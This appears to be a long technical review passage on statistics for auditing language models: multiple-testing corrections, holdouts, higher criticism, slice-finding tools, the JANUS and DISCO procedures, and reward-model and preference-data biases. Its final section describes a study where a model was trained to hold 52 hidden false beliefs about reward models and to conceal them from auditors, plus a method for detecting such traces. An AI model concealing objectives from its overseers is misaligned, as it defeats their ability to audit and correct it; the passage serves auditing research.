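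Cherian and Candès proved that flagging works for overlapping groups when each case is marked 0 or 1 and the target is known in advance. The proof doesn't cover comparisons of two models on the same prompts, because the change in a mark can be −1, 0 or 1. Cherian and Candès expect the method to work more widely, and their simulations support this, but developers who use it to compare models should check it on data with known changes.

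### Slices chosen after seeing the errors

All these corrections require a list of slices that doesn't depend on the results. Suppose instead that a developer reads the new model's bad answers, notices that many of them mention a drug by name, and tests that slice on the same data. The p-value will probably be small, but it is misleading because the developer would have tested a different slice if the bad answers had happened to share something else.

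A reader scanning the errors considers many slices without writing them down, so nobody knows how many tests to divide the significance threshold by. With 20 yes-or-no properties, there are 760 slices defined by two answers and 9,120 defined by three.

A holdout, data set aside from the search and used only to check its findings, solves this problem. The developer divides the graded prompts at random, searches one part in any way, writes down the definitions of the suspicious slices, and tests only those slices on the other part. If the search produced eight candidates, the developer corrects for only eight tests. The holdout also gives a fairer estimate of each effect, because the luck that made a slice stand out in the search doesn't carry over to the holdout.

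In *Measurement Under Selection*, Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026) gave a model 160 questions that required looking up codes in tables, and compared error rates between slices on two halves of the data. The largest gap was 67 points in the half used for searching and 48 points in the holdout. Of the six slices they confirmed, the three with the largest gaps in the search had smaller gaps in the holdout, and the other three had larger ones. Six overlapping slices are weak evidence for a general rule, but selection would produce this pattern.

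Another experiment shuffled the errors so that no slice had a real effect. Benjamini–Hochberg with a 10% limit still selected at least one slice in about 5% to 7% of runs. Also requiring the holdout to show a gap in the same direction of at least 10 points, a minimum chosen beforehand, reduced the share of runs with a false finding to about 1.5%.

The examples used to search for slices must stay separate from the holdout used to confirm them. Ten rewordings of one medical case should all go in the same part, or the holdout will repeat any chance pattern the search found. A developer who fails to confirm a slice, adjusts its definition and tries again on the same holdout has made the holdout part of the search. Repantis and colleagues also require that any errors used to suggest slices come from a third set of examples, because their search has its own statistical threshold.

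Splitting the data makes a real fall harder to detect. Suppose there are 1,000 slices with 158 prompts each per model, and the score on one slice has fallen by 20 points. If the developer listed the slices in advance, a Bonferroni correction on all the data has about a 47% chance of detecting the fall. The chance is about 25% if the developer instead splits the data in half, keeps every slice with a p-value below 0.05 in the first half (about 50 slices, nearly all of them false alarms), and retests only those on the second half with a Bonferroni correction for their number. A fixed list is therefore better when one exists, and a holdout is useful for slices that nobody thought of beforehand.

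Using ungraded answers may recover some of the loss. *Targeted Learning for Inference on Data Fairness* (2025) mentions a method by Gao and Gronsbell that predicts the missing results and calibrates the predictions against the graded cases.

### Detecting a distortion without locating it

Sometimes no slice stands out, but together the slices contain too many small p-values. Donoho and Jin (2004), in *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures*, retell a story by the statistician John Tukey about a young psychologist who runs 250 tests and is proud that 11 are significant at the 5% level. A senior colleague points out that chance alone would produce 12.5. Tukey suggested testing whether the share of significant results is higher than expected:

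√250 × (11/250 − 0.05) / √(0.05 × 0.95) = −0.43

A value of 2 or more would suggest that something in the whole set is real. Donoho and Jin extended this by calculating the excess at every threshold and keeping the largest. If N is the number of tests and p₍ᵢ₎ is the i-th smallest p-value, their statistic, called higher criticism, is the maximum over i of

√N × (i/N − p₍ᵢ₎) / √(p₍ᵢ₎(1 − p₍ᵢ₎))

In practice they limit i to the smaller p-values.

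A simulation from Donoho and Jin (2015), *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects*, shows how an auditor can know that something is wrong without knowing where. Of its million test results, 1,000 are shifted upward by two standard errors. A result must exceed about 5.3 standard errors to pass the Bonferroni correction, and on average fewer than one of the 1,000 does. But chance alone should put about 32 results above four standard errors, give or take six, and the shifted results add about 23. An auditor who sees 55 can be confident that some reflect real shifts, but can't tell which. Higher criticism clearly separated such data from pure noise.

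There is a precise limit to what any method can detect this way. Suppose that N^(1−β) of the N slices are distorted, so that a larger β means a rarer distortion. Let the shift in each of them be √(2r log N) standard errors, where log is the natural logarithm, so that a larger r means a stronger one. If the tests are independent and N is very large, detection is possible when r is above ρ(β) and impossible when r is below it:

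ρ(β) = β − 1/2, for 1/2 < β ≤ 3/4

ρ(β) = (1 − √(1 − β))², for 3/4 < β < 1

*Statistical Limits of Sparse Mixture Detection* (2021) credits this boundary to Ingster and then, independently, to Jin. Donoho and Jin proved that higher criticism succeeds everywhere above the boundary, even when β and r are unknown.

The rarer the distorted slices are, the stronger each distortion must be. With 10,000 slices and β = 0.6, about 40 slices are distorted, and the boundary is at r = 0.1, a shift of about 1.4 standard errors. A slice would need a shift of about 4.6 standard errors to pass a Bonferroni correction on its own.

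However, when β is 3/4 or more, the simpler method of looking at the smallest p-value works just as well in theory as higher criticism. With 1,000 slices, higher criticism therefore has an edge only if between about 6 and 32 of them are distorted. It has no edge for a distortion confined to the medical slice, unless the developer's slices are so fine that medical prompts fill a dozen of them.

The theory also applies to very large N, and real audits can fall well short of that. In the example with 10,000 slices, suppose each slice has 20 prompts per model and the 40 distorted slices fall by 20 points. That shift is 1.41 standard errors, just above the boundary. But chance alone puts about 23 slices beyond 2.8 standard errors, and the distorted ones add only about three, which is less than the usual variation in that count. Strong correlation between tests also causes problems, as Donoho and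 Jin note in their 2015 review, so the basic method is a poor fit for heavily overlapping slices.

A developer can also apply the idea to words, without defining slices of prompts. Donoho and Kipnis (2020), in *Higher Criticism to Compare Two Large Frequency Tables*, compare two tables of word counts that may differ in a few unknown words, as when two texts have different authors. They test each word separately and combine the p-values. For common words, r has to be twice as large as in the formula above, because both tables contain noise. (The slice example already allows for this, since its standard errors cover both models.) The same test could compare the answers of an old and a new model, but its theory treats the counts of different words as independent, and words on the same topic tend to appear together.

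### How far to distrust what a search finds

Medical researchers have long been wary of subgroup findings. In ISIS-2, a trial of about 17,000 patients with suspected heart attacks published in 1988, aspirin clearly reduced deaths. When the researchers divided the patients by star sign, aspirin appeared slightly harmful for those born under Gemini or Libra. Nobody believes the difference is real, but chance could have produced the same numbers in a medically plausible subgroup, and doctors might then have withheld a useful drug from those patients.

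Suppose an audit tests 1,000 slices, each with 79 prompts per model, and scores have really fallen by 20 points in 10 of them. Without a correction for multiple testing, the developer finds about 8 of the 10, along with about 50 false alarms. A reported slice is then much more likely to be a false alarm than a real distortion.

One objection to strict correction is that it hides the effects the audit is meant to find. With Bonferroni, the same developer finds only about one of the ten effects. Benjamini–Hochberg does little better here because its thresholds loosen only when many p-values are small.

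Examining slices closely is more worthwhile in language model audits than in medical trials. Preference training can reward a feature in one context and penalize it in another, whereas a drug usually acts in much the same way on people with different star signs. A developer can also check a possible false alarm with new prompts in an afternoon, while a medical researcher may need another trial.

With new prompts, a developer can search leniently and then check the results strictly. If the developer first tests all 1,000 slices at the 5% threshold with 106 prompts each, about 59 slices will be flagged, 9 of which have real distortions. The developer then tests the flagged slices on 214 new prompts each, with a Bonferroni correction for 59 tests. Across both stages, each real distortion has about an 81% chance of being found. The total is about 119,000 prompts per model, half of what a single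 strict test would need for about the same power.

The developer can give the most important slices a larger share of the threshold. For example, it can reserve half of the 5% for medical advice before seeing any results and divide the other half equally among the remaining 999 slices. The medical slice then needs 95 prompts per model instead of 240, while the requirement for each of the others rises only from 240 to 256.

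## Trials of slice-finding methods

Software can search for bad slices automatically, and researchers have measured how often these searches succeed. In the clearest trials, researchers know the right answer because they planted a bad slice or scrambled the data to remove any real pattern. In other trials, they retest each finding on new examples.

### Earlier tools

*Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (Chung, Kraska and colleagues, 2018) described SliceFinder, a tool for data in tables. It first tests slices defined by a single property, such as one occupation, and then tries combinations. It flags a slice if the model's errors there are significantly worse than on the rest of the data and the gap is large compared with the usual variation between examples. SliceFinder limits false discoveries with alpha-investing, which starts with a small allowance for error, uses some of it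 on each test and adds to it after each discovery. Unlike the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, alpha-investing doesn't require the developer to know the number of tests in advance.

Chung and colleagues planted bad slices by flipping labels at random, and SliceFinder located them more accurately than a method that grouped similar examples. These trials did not include the significance test. SliceFinder also favors large slices, because those affect a model's overall quality most, so it is poorly suited to finding narrow distortions.

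*SliceLine* (Sagadeeva and Boehm, 2021) made an exhaustive search of property combinations practical by skipping those that match too few examples or contain too few errors to rank near the top.

Images and recordings have no ready-made columns to slice by. Domino, a tool by Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), converts each example into a list of numbers that places similar examples close together, then looks for clusters with many errors. The researchers built 1,235 tests from photographs, chest X-rays and brain recordings, each with at least one known slice on which the model performed poorly. Domino found 36% of these slices, while earlier methods found no more than 23%.

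In a more recent trial, *SubROC*, Siegl, Coşkun and colleagues (2025) searched five datasets for slices of at least 20 cases where a classifier ranked people poorly. When slices were selected only by how badly the classifier did on them, the top five in each dataset averaged only 22 to 29 cases, and just one of the 25 was significant on separate data. Slices selected this way tend to look worse than they are because of chance, an effect called the winner's curse, which is strongest in small slices.

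Siegl and colleagues also planted a fault in a slice of 54 people, about 0.4% of the data they searched. The plain search missed the slice. A version that gave extra weight to larger and more balanced slices ranked it first, but only with one of three performance measures. The fault was also extreme. Before it was planted, the classifier ranked a random positive case in the slice above a random negative one 90% of the time, and afterward only 10%.

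### How JANUS uses decoys

JANUS, the procedure that Repantis and colleagues used in their audit of table lookups, doesn't search for slices. It checks a list that someone else has written, in five steps:

1. The auditor fixes a list of yes-or-no properties, such as "the question is long", before seeing any errors from the audit.
2. The auditor divides the examples at random into a search half and a holdout, and computes each property's gap in the search half. The gap is the error rate with the property minus the error rate without it.
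3. The software makes decoys. Each decoy is a copy of a real property with its yes and no labels shuffled among the examples. It covers as many examples as the original, so its gap shows what chance can produce in a slice of that size.
4. The software picks the lowest threshold at which chance would explain at most 10% of the properties that pass.
5. A property that passes must then show a gap of at least 10 points in the same direction on the holdout.

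The estimate in the fourth step is

estimated false share = (L/K) × D / R

where L is the number of real properties, K the number of decoys, R the number of real properties whose gap reaches the threshold, and D the number of decoys whose gap does. Suppose 6 of 10 properties pass, along with 10 of 200 decoys. Then 5% of decoys pass by chance, so about half a property out of 10 should too, and the estimated false share is 0.5/6, or 8%. With 13 decoys it would be 11%, and the threshold would have to rise.

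The 160-question audit of table lookups used Claude Haiku 4.5. Repantis and colleagues deliberately made some questions harder by requiring three lookups, instead of one, to get from a project to its code. The error rate was 65% on these questions and 7.5% on the others. JANUS confirmed six of the ten properties, but five of the six involved the three-lookup chain, so they are mostly one finding in several forms. The sixth was a lower error rate when the relevant rows were near the ends of the tables. When the researchers repeated the random split 200 times, JANUS confirmed the three-lookup chain every time and the least stable of the six properties 132 times.

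Benjamini–Hochberg with a 10% limit selected the same six properties without decoys, and all six passed the same holdout check. An uncorrected test at the 5% threshold is usually less cautious, but it selected only four. With six findings out of ten, the Benjamini–Hochberg p-value cutoff is 0.10 × 6/10 = 0.06, slightly looser than 0.05.

JANUS confirmed no high-error groups in samples from two public benchmarks. One sample had 150 questions and seven properties and came from MuSiQue, a test that requires combining facts from several paragraphs. The other had 115 questions and 41 properties and came from LongBench v2, a test of reading long documents. On LongBench v2, SliceLine found a group defined by three properties with an error rate of 93%, compared with 51% overall. JANUS did not test that combination, so the group's high error rate could be a real pattern or could be due to chance,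 since some of the many small groups would have high error rates by luck.

### What the empty results can rule out

Repantis and colleagues simulated audits with the same numbers of examples, properties and decoys. One property raised the error rate above a baseline of 40%, and the others had no effect. The table shows how often JANUS confirmed that property.

| True difference | Table lookups | MuSiQue | LongBench v2 |
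|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 0.9% | 1.0% | 0.4% |
| 10 points | 3.3% | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| 15 points | 8.7% | 9.7% | 3.8% |
| Difference needed for about 80% power | 36–37 points | 36–37 points | 46–47 points |

The empty results on the public benchmarks therefore rule out very little. If a property had raised the error rate on LongBench v2 from 40% to 55%, JANUS would have missed it about 96% of the time.

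These figures are also optimistic, because every simulated property applied to about half the examples. The real LongBench v2 audit allowed slices with as few as three examples in the search half. With an overall error rate near 50%, the three answers in such a slice are all right or all wrong about a quarter of the time, which produces a gap of about 50 points by chance. JANUS applies one threshold to every property, so decoys of tiny slices can raise the threshold for large slices too.

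A slice with a 2% share would not even have entered these audits. It would contain two or three of the 115 to 160 examples, and all three audits required more than that. A larger audit could include it. Repantis and colleagues give an approximate formula for the number of holdout examples needed:

n = z₂² / (δ − c)² × [p₁(1 − p₁)/π + p₀(1 − p₀)/(1 − π)]

Here p₀ and p₁ are the error rates outside and inside the slice, δ is the difference between them, and c is the 10-point minimum. The medical slice makes up 2% of examples and has a 40% error rate, compared with 20% elsewhere. To give it an 80% chance of passing, the holdout needs about 860 examples, 17 of them medical. If the true difference were 15 points, the holdout would need about 3,300. The search half needs its own examples in addition to these.

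The minimum makes JANUS miss small differences, and more data can't fix this. As the holdout grows, the measured gap settles near the true one, so JANUS becomes less likely to confirm a real difference of under 10 points. This is reasonable if the auditor doesn't care about differences that small, but an empty result doesn't show whether they exist.

### False alarms with too few decoys

Repantis and colleagues also ran JANUS on the shuffled errors they had used to test Benjamini–Hochberg. Any finding in the shuffled errors is false. The next table shows how often each method selected at least one property, before and after the holdout check. Both methods had a nominal limit of 10%.

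| Audit | JANUS, search half | JANUS, after holdout | Benjamini–Hochberg, search half | Benjamini–Hochberg, after holdout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table lookups | 11.0% | 3.3% | 5.4% | 1.4% |
| MuSiQue | 9.9% | 2.6% | 6.6% | 1.6% |
| LongBench v2 | 23.0% | 8.5% | 4.6% | 1.4% |

JANUS did worst on LongBench v2 because it had only 100 decoys for 41 properties. Each decoy that passes counts as 0.41 false findings, so a single property can pass only if its gap is larger than every decoy's. If none of the gaps is real, each of the 141 is equally likely to be the largest, so the largest belongs to a property rather than a decoy in 41/141, or 29%, of cases. This assumes that the properties are unrelated, but they overlap in practice, which probably explains why the simulated figure is somewhat lower.

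In a paired simulation, using 1,000 decoys reduced the false alarm rate before the holdout from 22.6% to 9.8%. Adding decoys takes little extra work because it requires no new answers from the model. Even so, this trial gives little reason to prefer JANUS to Benjamini–Hochberg, which needs no decoys when an exact test is available. Repantis and colleagues do not claim that JANUS is better.

On LongBench v2, JANUS also confirmed something false 8.5% of the time when there were no real differences, but confirmed one particular true difference of 10 points only 1.5% of the time. The two simulations were built differently, so these rates are only roughly comparable, but a single confirmed property from an audit like this would be weak evidence.

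### Letting a model propose the slices

JANUS can only check properties on its list. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (Madras, Wang and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2026) studies audits in which a language model acts as an investigator. The investigator proposes a pattern, writes prompts to test for it and examines the answers of the model under audit, called the target.

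One approach defines a behavior as a null hypothesis that a statistical test has rejected. In one task, the null hypothesis is that a recipe for some type of dish is shorter in English than in French at most 10% of the time. If the test rejects this for cold desserts, say, the investigator has discovered a behavior. A few striking examples are not enough, because the claim is about how often something happens across a class of prompts.

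The researchers first tried five methods without any statistical check. In the simplest, the investigator prompted the target to describe patterns in its outputs. In the most elaborate, the investigator logged every answer and used the log to plan further prompts. Averaged over all tasks, the five methods' false discovery rates ranged from about 0.4 to nearly 1, so at least four in ten reported patterns were probably false.

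The rates varied a lot by task and investigator. The log-keeping method had a rate of only 0.14 on one text task but 0.71 on an image task. On recipes, a method that wrote unusual prompts in response to earlier answers had a rate of 0.08 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as investigator and 0.83 with Gemini 3.5 Flash. Stronger models than these exist and might make fewer false claims. Self-description was especially unreliable. One image model's description of itself included frequent failures to complete mirror images of mazes, snowflakes and other dense patterns, but the model succeeded on 99 of 100 new patterns of this kind.

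### E-values as betting returns

Ordinary p-values usually assume a fixed testing plan, so they may not be valid when an investigator uses earlier results to decide what to test next. Madras and colleagues use e-values instead. An e-value is the return on a $1 bet against the null hypothesis, with odds set so that the expected return is at most $1 if the null hypothesis is true. A return of $100 is strong evidence against the null hypothesis, because the chance of a return that large would be at most 1% if the hypothesis were true.

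One way to turn a p-value into an e-value is

E = κ × p^(κ − 1)

where κ is a number between 0 and 1 that the auditor chooses in advance. With κ = 0.5, a p-value of 0.25 gives an e-value of 1, so the bettor breaks even, and a p-value of 0.01 gives 5. The bettor can stake all the winnings from one batch of prompts on the next. E-values from successive batches therefore multiply, and the investigator can look at the total before deciding whether to continue.

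Suppose an investigator suspects that more than 20% of a model's medical answers are unacceptable, and the true figure is 40%. A typical batch of 30 prompts produces 12 unacceptable answers. If the true rate were 20%, the chance of 12 or more would be 0.0095, which gives an e-value of about 5.1. E-values from separate batches are multiplied, so two such batches give 26 and three give 135.

An audit that tests many hypotheses needs a higher bar. The eBH procedure, by Wang and Ramdas (2020), in *False discovery rate control with e-values*, is a version of Benjamini–Hochberg for e-values. With K hypotheses and a false discovery limit α, it finds the largest k for which

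k × E₍ₖ₎ / K ≥ 1/α

where E₍ₖ₎ is the k-th largest e-value, and reports the top k hypotheses. With 30 hypotheses and a 10% limit, a lone finding needs an e-value of 300, but ten findings need only 30 each. Wang and Ramdas proved that the limit holds however the tests depend on one another, with no extra correction. This suits an investigator whose hypotheses overlap in unpredictable ways.

The drawback of eBH is low power. According to *Boosting e-BH via conditional calibration* (2024), its false discovery rate is often far below the limit, so it discards real effects unnecessarily. For example, a p-value of 0.001 is low enough to be the only finding among 30 tests under Benjamini–Hochberg, where the threshold is 0.0033. With κ = 0.5, the same p-value converts to an e-value of only 16, but eBH requires 300.

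Madras and colleagues added eBH to each of the five methods. The investigator used half its prompts to search and the other half to test its proposals. This lowered the average false discovery rates to around the 10% target or below, although the rates for a few individual image tasks stayed higher, at up to 29%. It also reduced true discoveries by 36% on average. Some of that loss may come from the shorter search rather than from eBH, because the total number of prompts stayed the same.

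### How DISCO adjusts to the number of hypotheses

The eBH procedure requires the auditor to set K, the maximum number of hypotheses, in advance. An investigator with 900 prompts in batches of 30 could test up to 30 hypotheses, so K has to be 30. If the investigator spends three batches on each hypothesis, it tests only 10, but a lone finding still needs an e-value of at least 300. With K = 10, the threshold would be 100, and the medical finding, which has an e-value of 135, would pass.

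Simply replacing K with the number of hypotheses actually tested would be a mistake, because that number can depend on chance. If an investigator stopped proposing hypotheses as soon as one did well by chance, K would be small exactly when a false finding looked strong.

DISCO prevents this in two ways. The part of the system that chooses what to test receives the earlier hypotheses and a coarse label for each, such as weak or moderate evidence, but none of the target's answers. Testing of a hypothesis ends permanently once its e-value reaches 50 or it has used three batches. These rules let Madras and colleagues calculate how much the choice of K could have depended on luck and adjust the limit accordingly. The guarantee fails if a false hypothesis reaches an e-value of 50, which they estimate had about a 3% chance of happening in an average run.

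In the first test, a simulation with known patterns, DISCO stayed within its false discovery limit. It found more of the patterns than a similar search with K fixed in advance, although both found only a small share. A simpler rule, which reported any hypothesis whose e-value passed 1/α, found the most patterns but exceeded the limit.

With real models, DISCO averaged about seven verified discoveries per run, and the search with a fixed K averaged about four. The next table compares DISCO with the log-keeping investigator. Each cell gives the number of verified findings per run, followed by the estimated share of reported findings that were false.

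| Task | Investigator alone | Investigator with eBH | DISCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipes shorter in English than in French | 4.3 (19%) | 3.0 (1%) | 7.7 (0%) |
| Answers without hedging words | 6.2 (14%) | 6.2 (0%) | 11.7 (1%) |
| Cat color in images | 5.4 (46%) | 4.0 (13%) | 6.5 (2%) |
| Right- and left-handed people in images | 2.9 (71%) | 1.9 (17%) | 13.2 (0%) |
| Completing mirror images | 2.3 (41%) | 1.3 (0%) | 1.1 (0%) |

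DISCO more than made up for the discoveries lost to eBH on every task except the last. On that task, each batch used 50 of the 400 prompts, so a run had only eight batches. The comparison is somewhat uneven because the instructions for the simpler methods capped the number of patterns they could report.

Adjusting K may also matter less in practice than in theory. With real models, the simpler rule that exceeded its limit in the simulation produced about eight verified findings per run on text and six on images, and almost none were false. DISCO's measured false discovery rate averaged about 1% or less, far below the 10% allowed, so DISCO is probably still stricter than necessary.

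### How far replication can verify a finding

Nobody has a complete list of a real model's habits, so Madras and colleagues checked each finding by replication. A fresh copy of the investigator wrote 100 new prompts and ran a new test, and the finding counted as verified if the p-value was 0.05 or less. This is far better than trusting the original search, but about 5% of false findings still pass by luck, and real but modest habits often fail. For example, if the null hypothesis allows a rate of 10% and the true rate is 15%, the test detects the habit only about 43% of the time.

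The researchers estimated false discovery rates with a method that accounts for some of this. If a finding is false, its p-value in the replication is equally likely to fall above or below 0.5, while a real effect rarely produces one above 0.5. They therefore estimated the number of false findings by doubling the number of p-values above 0.5. For example, if two of ten findings had p-values above 0.5, they would estimate that four were false.

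Replication cannot catch an error that both rounds share. The same models wrote the prompts and judged the answers in both rounds, so if an investigator consistently mislabeled left hands as right hands in certain images, the second round could appear to verify a pattern that doesn't exist. Madras and colleagues also caution that a finding may not hold for prompts written in a different way.

The habits were mild. One verified finding was that an image model drew more orange cats for prompts describing a gentle cat than for prompts describing an angry one. Another was that it showed people using their right hand more often in sports than in everyday tasks such as writing. These are good tests of whether a method can establish a statistical pattern, but they don't show whether it would find a harmful habit, or one that a model had learned to hide. Audits of models with planted quirks test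 that more directly.

### Where the two studies agree

Both studies found that many plausible patterns disappear on new data. In a separate analysis of LongBench v2, Repantis and colleagues found that 20 of 34 properties had gaps of at least 10 points in the search half. Only one stood out clearly from the decoys, and its gap shrank from 36 points to 5 on the holdout. The problem is larger when language models propose the patterns, because they can produce a convincing explanation for almost any set of answers.

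Moderate effects are hard to confirm in both designs. Madras and colleagues did not report power for effects of known size, but the medical example gives a rough idea. Suppose the rate of bad answers has risen from 20% to 30% instead of 40%. A typical batch of 30 then has nine bad answers and an e-value of 1.4, and three such batches have a combined e-value of only 2.7, far below 100. DISCO also drops a hypothesis once its e-value falls below 0.99. With κ = 0.5, that would happen after the first batch about 28% of the time. Its limit of three batches per hypothesis leaves more prompts for testing other hypotheses, but a developer worried about a 10-point change needs a larger, dedicated test.

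The studies differ most on rare slices. JANUS works with a fixed set of examples, so a slice that makes up 2% of them has almost no data. DISCO writes its own prompts and can put 90 of them into any context, however rare it is in normal use. This removes the dilution problem, but the investigator has to choose the right context. In these trials its instructions helped a lot by naming the subject, the measurement and usually the baseline rate. An investigator that uses 900 prompts to test the length of recipes collects no data on medical advice.

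## Experiments on preference data and reward models

In preference training, people's choices are used to train a reward model, which is then used to train a language model, so researchers can look for a bias in the choices or in either model. Several groups have measured a particular bias and an overall score on the same reward model, which shows directly whether the score reflects the bias. Others have planted a bias in a language model and counted how often an audit found it.

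### Rewriting answers to isolate one feature

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested whether reward models overvalue five features of an answer: length, list formatting, jargon, agreement with the user, and vagueness. They had GPT-4o rewrite an answer to strengthen one feature, then rewrite the result to weaken that feature. They targeted one feature at a time because ordinary long answers, for example, may also contain better information than short ones. Comparing the two rewrites with each other should also reduce the influence of general effects of machine rewriting.

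The sample had 100 queries per feature. Three people compared each pair of answers, and the majority vote decided which was better. For vagueness, the three were the researchers, because the questions were about their field. Four reward models scored the same pairs and on average disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of them. The disagreement rate was above 50% for jargon and vagueness, but only about 15% for list formatting, which people preferred about as often as the reward models scored it higher.

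Noise in the human votes probably explains part of the disagreement. The study's measure of agreement counts a unanimous vote as 100% and a two-to-one vote as 67%, so three people flipping coins would average 75%. The human voters averaged 71.9% for length and 74.1% for agreement with the user, so their majority vote is a weak standard for those two features. They agreed most about vagueness, at 85.7%.

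Bharadwaj and colleagues then retrained the reward models to rely less on each feature. They took training pairs in which neither answer had the feature and added it to the rejected answer, which stayed labeled as rejected. With 500 to 1,000 examples per feature, average disagreement fell to 32.5%. The average score on RewardBench, a benchmark that checks whether a reward model scores the better answer higher, hardly changed. The next table gives the changes in percentage points.

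| Feature | Change in how often models preferred it | Change in disagreement with people | 95% interval for disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 | −17.8 to 11.0 |
| Agreement with the user | −7.9 | +3.8 | −11.0 to 18.7 |
| List formatting | −10.0 | +4.7 | −5.4 to 14.9 |

Excluding ties and split votes left only 85 to 98 pairs per feature, enough to reliably detect changes of roughly 20 points or more. Only the improvements for vagueness and jargon are clearly real. The average improvement of 6.9 points also includes two features on which disagreement may have risen, which would partly offset the improvements on the others.

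This experiment shows that RewardBench is an insensitive metric for these biases. A bias toward vague answers can change a RewardBench result only when the two answers differ in vagueness and the reward model would otherwise score them about equally. The experiment is not an example of dilution, because all five features are broad. Almost any answer can be long, vague or full of jargon.

### Biases in newer reward models

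High benchmark scores don't rule out such biases in newer reward models either. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, including the leader on RewardBench 2, a later version of the benchmark. The models' accuracy at choosing a correct answer over a wrong one fell by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer began with an admission of uncertainty. An older model favored long answers to math problems, while several newer ones penalized them. The newer models' developers had trained them on data meant to remove the preference for length, and probably overcorrected.

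To reduce the bias against uncertainty, Fein and colleagues measured the average difference in a reward model's internal activity between hedged and direct answers. They then removed activity in the direction of that difference before the model produced its score. This weakened the preference for confident answers in all five models without significantly reducing accuracy on RewardBench 2. A developer who looked only at that benchmark would have had little reason to prefer the corrected version.

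*BIASREDUCER* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) includes a test built from Arena votes, using only pairs in which an answer's style conflicted with people's preference. Five reward models chose the preferred answer in 20% to 51% of these pairs, while guessing would get 50%. Adjusting the last step of the scoring raised accuracy by an average of 18 points. If such pairs made up 5% of an ordinary benchmark and nothing else changed, the same improvement would raise the overall score by 0.9 points.

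### Extracting preferences from the data

These studies started with a list of suspected biases. Movva and colleagues instead extracted features from the preference data itself, in four steps:

1. They converted each response into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtracted one response's embedding from the other's.
2. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that has to reconstruct each difference from a few features. It had 32 features per dataset and used an average of four per pair.
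3. A language model read pairs in which a feature was strong and described it in words. Another model tested each description on 300 other pairs, and the researchers kept only descriptions that matched the feature better than chance would explain.
4. A regression estimated how much each feature changed a response's chance of winning, with length held constant.

The results include how common a feature is and how strongly it predicts people's choices. These correspond to the slice share and the slice effect.

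| Dataset | Feature of the response | Share of pairs | Change in win rate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena | Uses headings, lists and bold text | 45% | +19 |
| Arena | Refuses the request | 16% | −31 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasizes sustainability | 13% | −34 |
| HH-RLHF | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | 9% | −14 |
| PRISM | Gives substantive information about abortion | 4% | +11 |

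The preference about abortion amounts to 0.04 × 11 = 0.44 points when averaged over all the pairs in PRISM, almost the same as the overall fall in the medical example. The preference against refusals in Arena amounts to about 5 points.

The share of pairs with a given feature depends on how the researchers measure it. The refusal feature was active in 16% of Arena pairs, but a language model detected explicit refusals in only 8.8%. The feature probably also covers partial refusals and similar responses.

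This method is better at finding common features than rare ones. With 32 features and an average of four per pair, the average feature appears in one pair out of eight. A preference that affects 1% of pairs may not get a feature of its own. Using more features helps to some extent. On Community Alignment, a dataset of conversations about values, increasing the number of features from 32 to 128 raised the number that were distinct and well described from 24 to 72.

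The sustainability result shows how a reasonable preference could become a narrow distortion. People rejected answers that brought up the environment when someone asked about formal clothes or building a website. A reward model trained on these choices could also penalize answers that discuss the environment even when someone asks about it. An evaluation with few environmental questions would probably miss this.

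### Opposite preferences in different datasets

To compare datasets, Movva and colleagues had a language model label the same features in 10,000 pairs from each of five datasets. Arena voters strongly favored an informal tone, while the largest effect in PRISM was a preference against it. Reddit users favored responses that stressed harms and criticism, but people in Community Alignment tended to reject them. The datasets also conflicted over safety when each was analyzed separately. People in HH-RLHF preferred responses that avoided helping with unethical requests, while Arena voters disliked refusals more than any other feature.

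If a developer pools these datasets, opposite preferences can cancel out. The reward model may then learn little about the feature, or learn whichever preference has more examples. The comparison left out features that appeared in less than 5% of a dataset (500 of 10,000 pairs), so it can't show whether rare preferences conflict as often. A feature in 1% of pairs would have appeared in about 100 pairs, and a win rate near 50% has a standard error of 5 percentage points at that sample size.

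### Correcting up to 1,000 labels

In the Arena pairs where the refusal feature was strongest, one response correctly refused a harmful request, and the other often complied. Voters overwhelmingly chose the less safe response. Movva and colleagues trained a small reward model on the Arena data, then repeated the training after swapping the winner and loser in up to 1,000 of these pairs. Their data came from two releases totaling about 240,000 comparisons before filtering.

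The correction raised the reward model's accuracy on the safety section of RewardBench 2 from 8.9% to 46.2%, where guessing would give 25%. Movva and colleagues report this as a gain of 37%, meaning percentage points, but the score became about five times as high. Before the correction, the model did much worse than chance because it had learned to favor unsafe answers.

The claim that the correction did no harm elsewhere is based on the benchmark's other sections, such as math and following instructions. Accuracy there stayed within the original model's 95% confidence interval, which doesn't rule out a small loss. The corrected reward model still chose wrongly on more than half of the safety questions. The experiment also didn't use it to train a language model, so it doesn't show how much safer that language model would be.

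The same 1,000 swaps moved the ratings of 16 out of 30 models by at least 50 points on a leaderboard calculated from Arena votes. A 50-point gap between two models means that the higher-rated one wins 57% of the time. A small share of votes can therefore change an aggregate a lot if it affects some models much more than others. Recent models with high ratings tended to lose the most, probably because they refuse less often.

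### A model with 52 false beliefs

The invented reward model that favors chocolate in recipes comes from Anthropic's 2025 study of hidden objectives. The researchers trained a language model to hold 52 false beliefs about what reward models prefer, then trained it to conceal them. Teams of auditors tried to find out what was wrong with the model. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) reports that some teams failed even after tens of researcher-hours.

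Many of the 52 beliefs concern contexts that a general evaluation would rarely include. Two examples are that reward models penalize a particular feature of the programming language Kotlin and that they penalize English loanwords in Hindi answers.

Kocher and colleagues looked for traces of these beliefs without writing prompts about any of the topics. They ran an open copy of the model, built on Llama 3.3 70B, and the original Llama on the same ordinary text. At each position, they compared the scores the two models gave to every possible next token (a word or part of a word) and listed the tokens whose scores had risen most. They then counted which tokens appeared most often across these lists. They recommend using 1,000 texts with 30 positions each.

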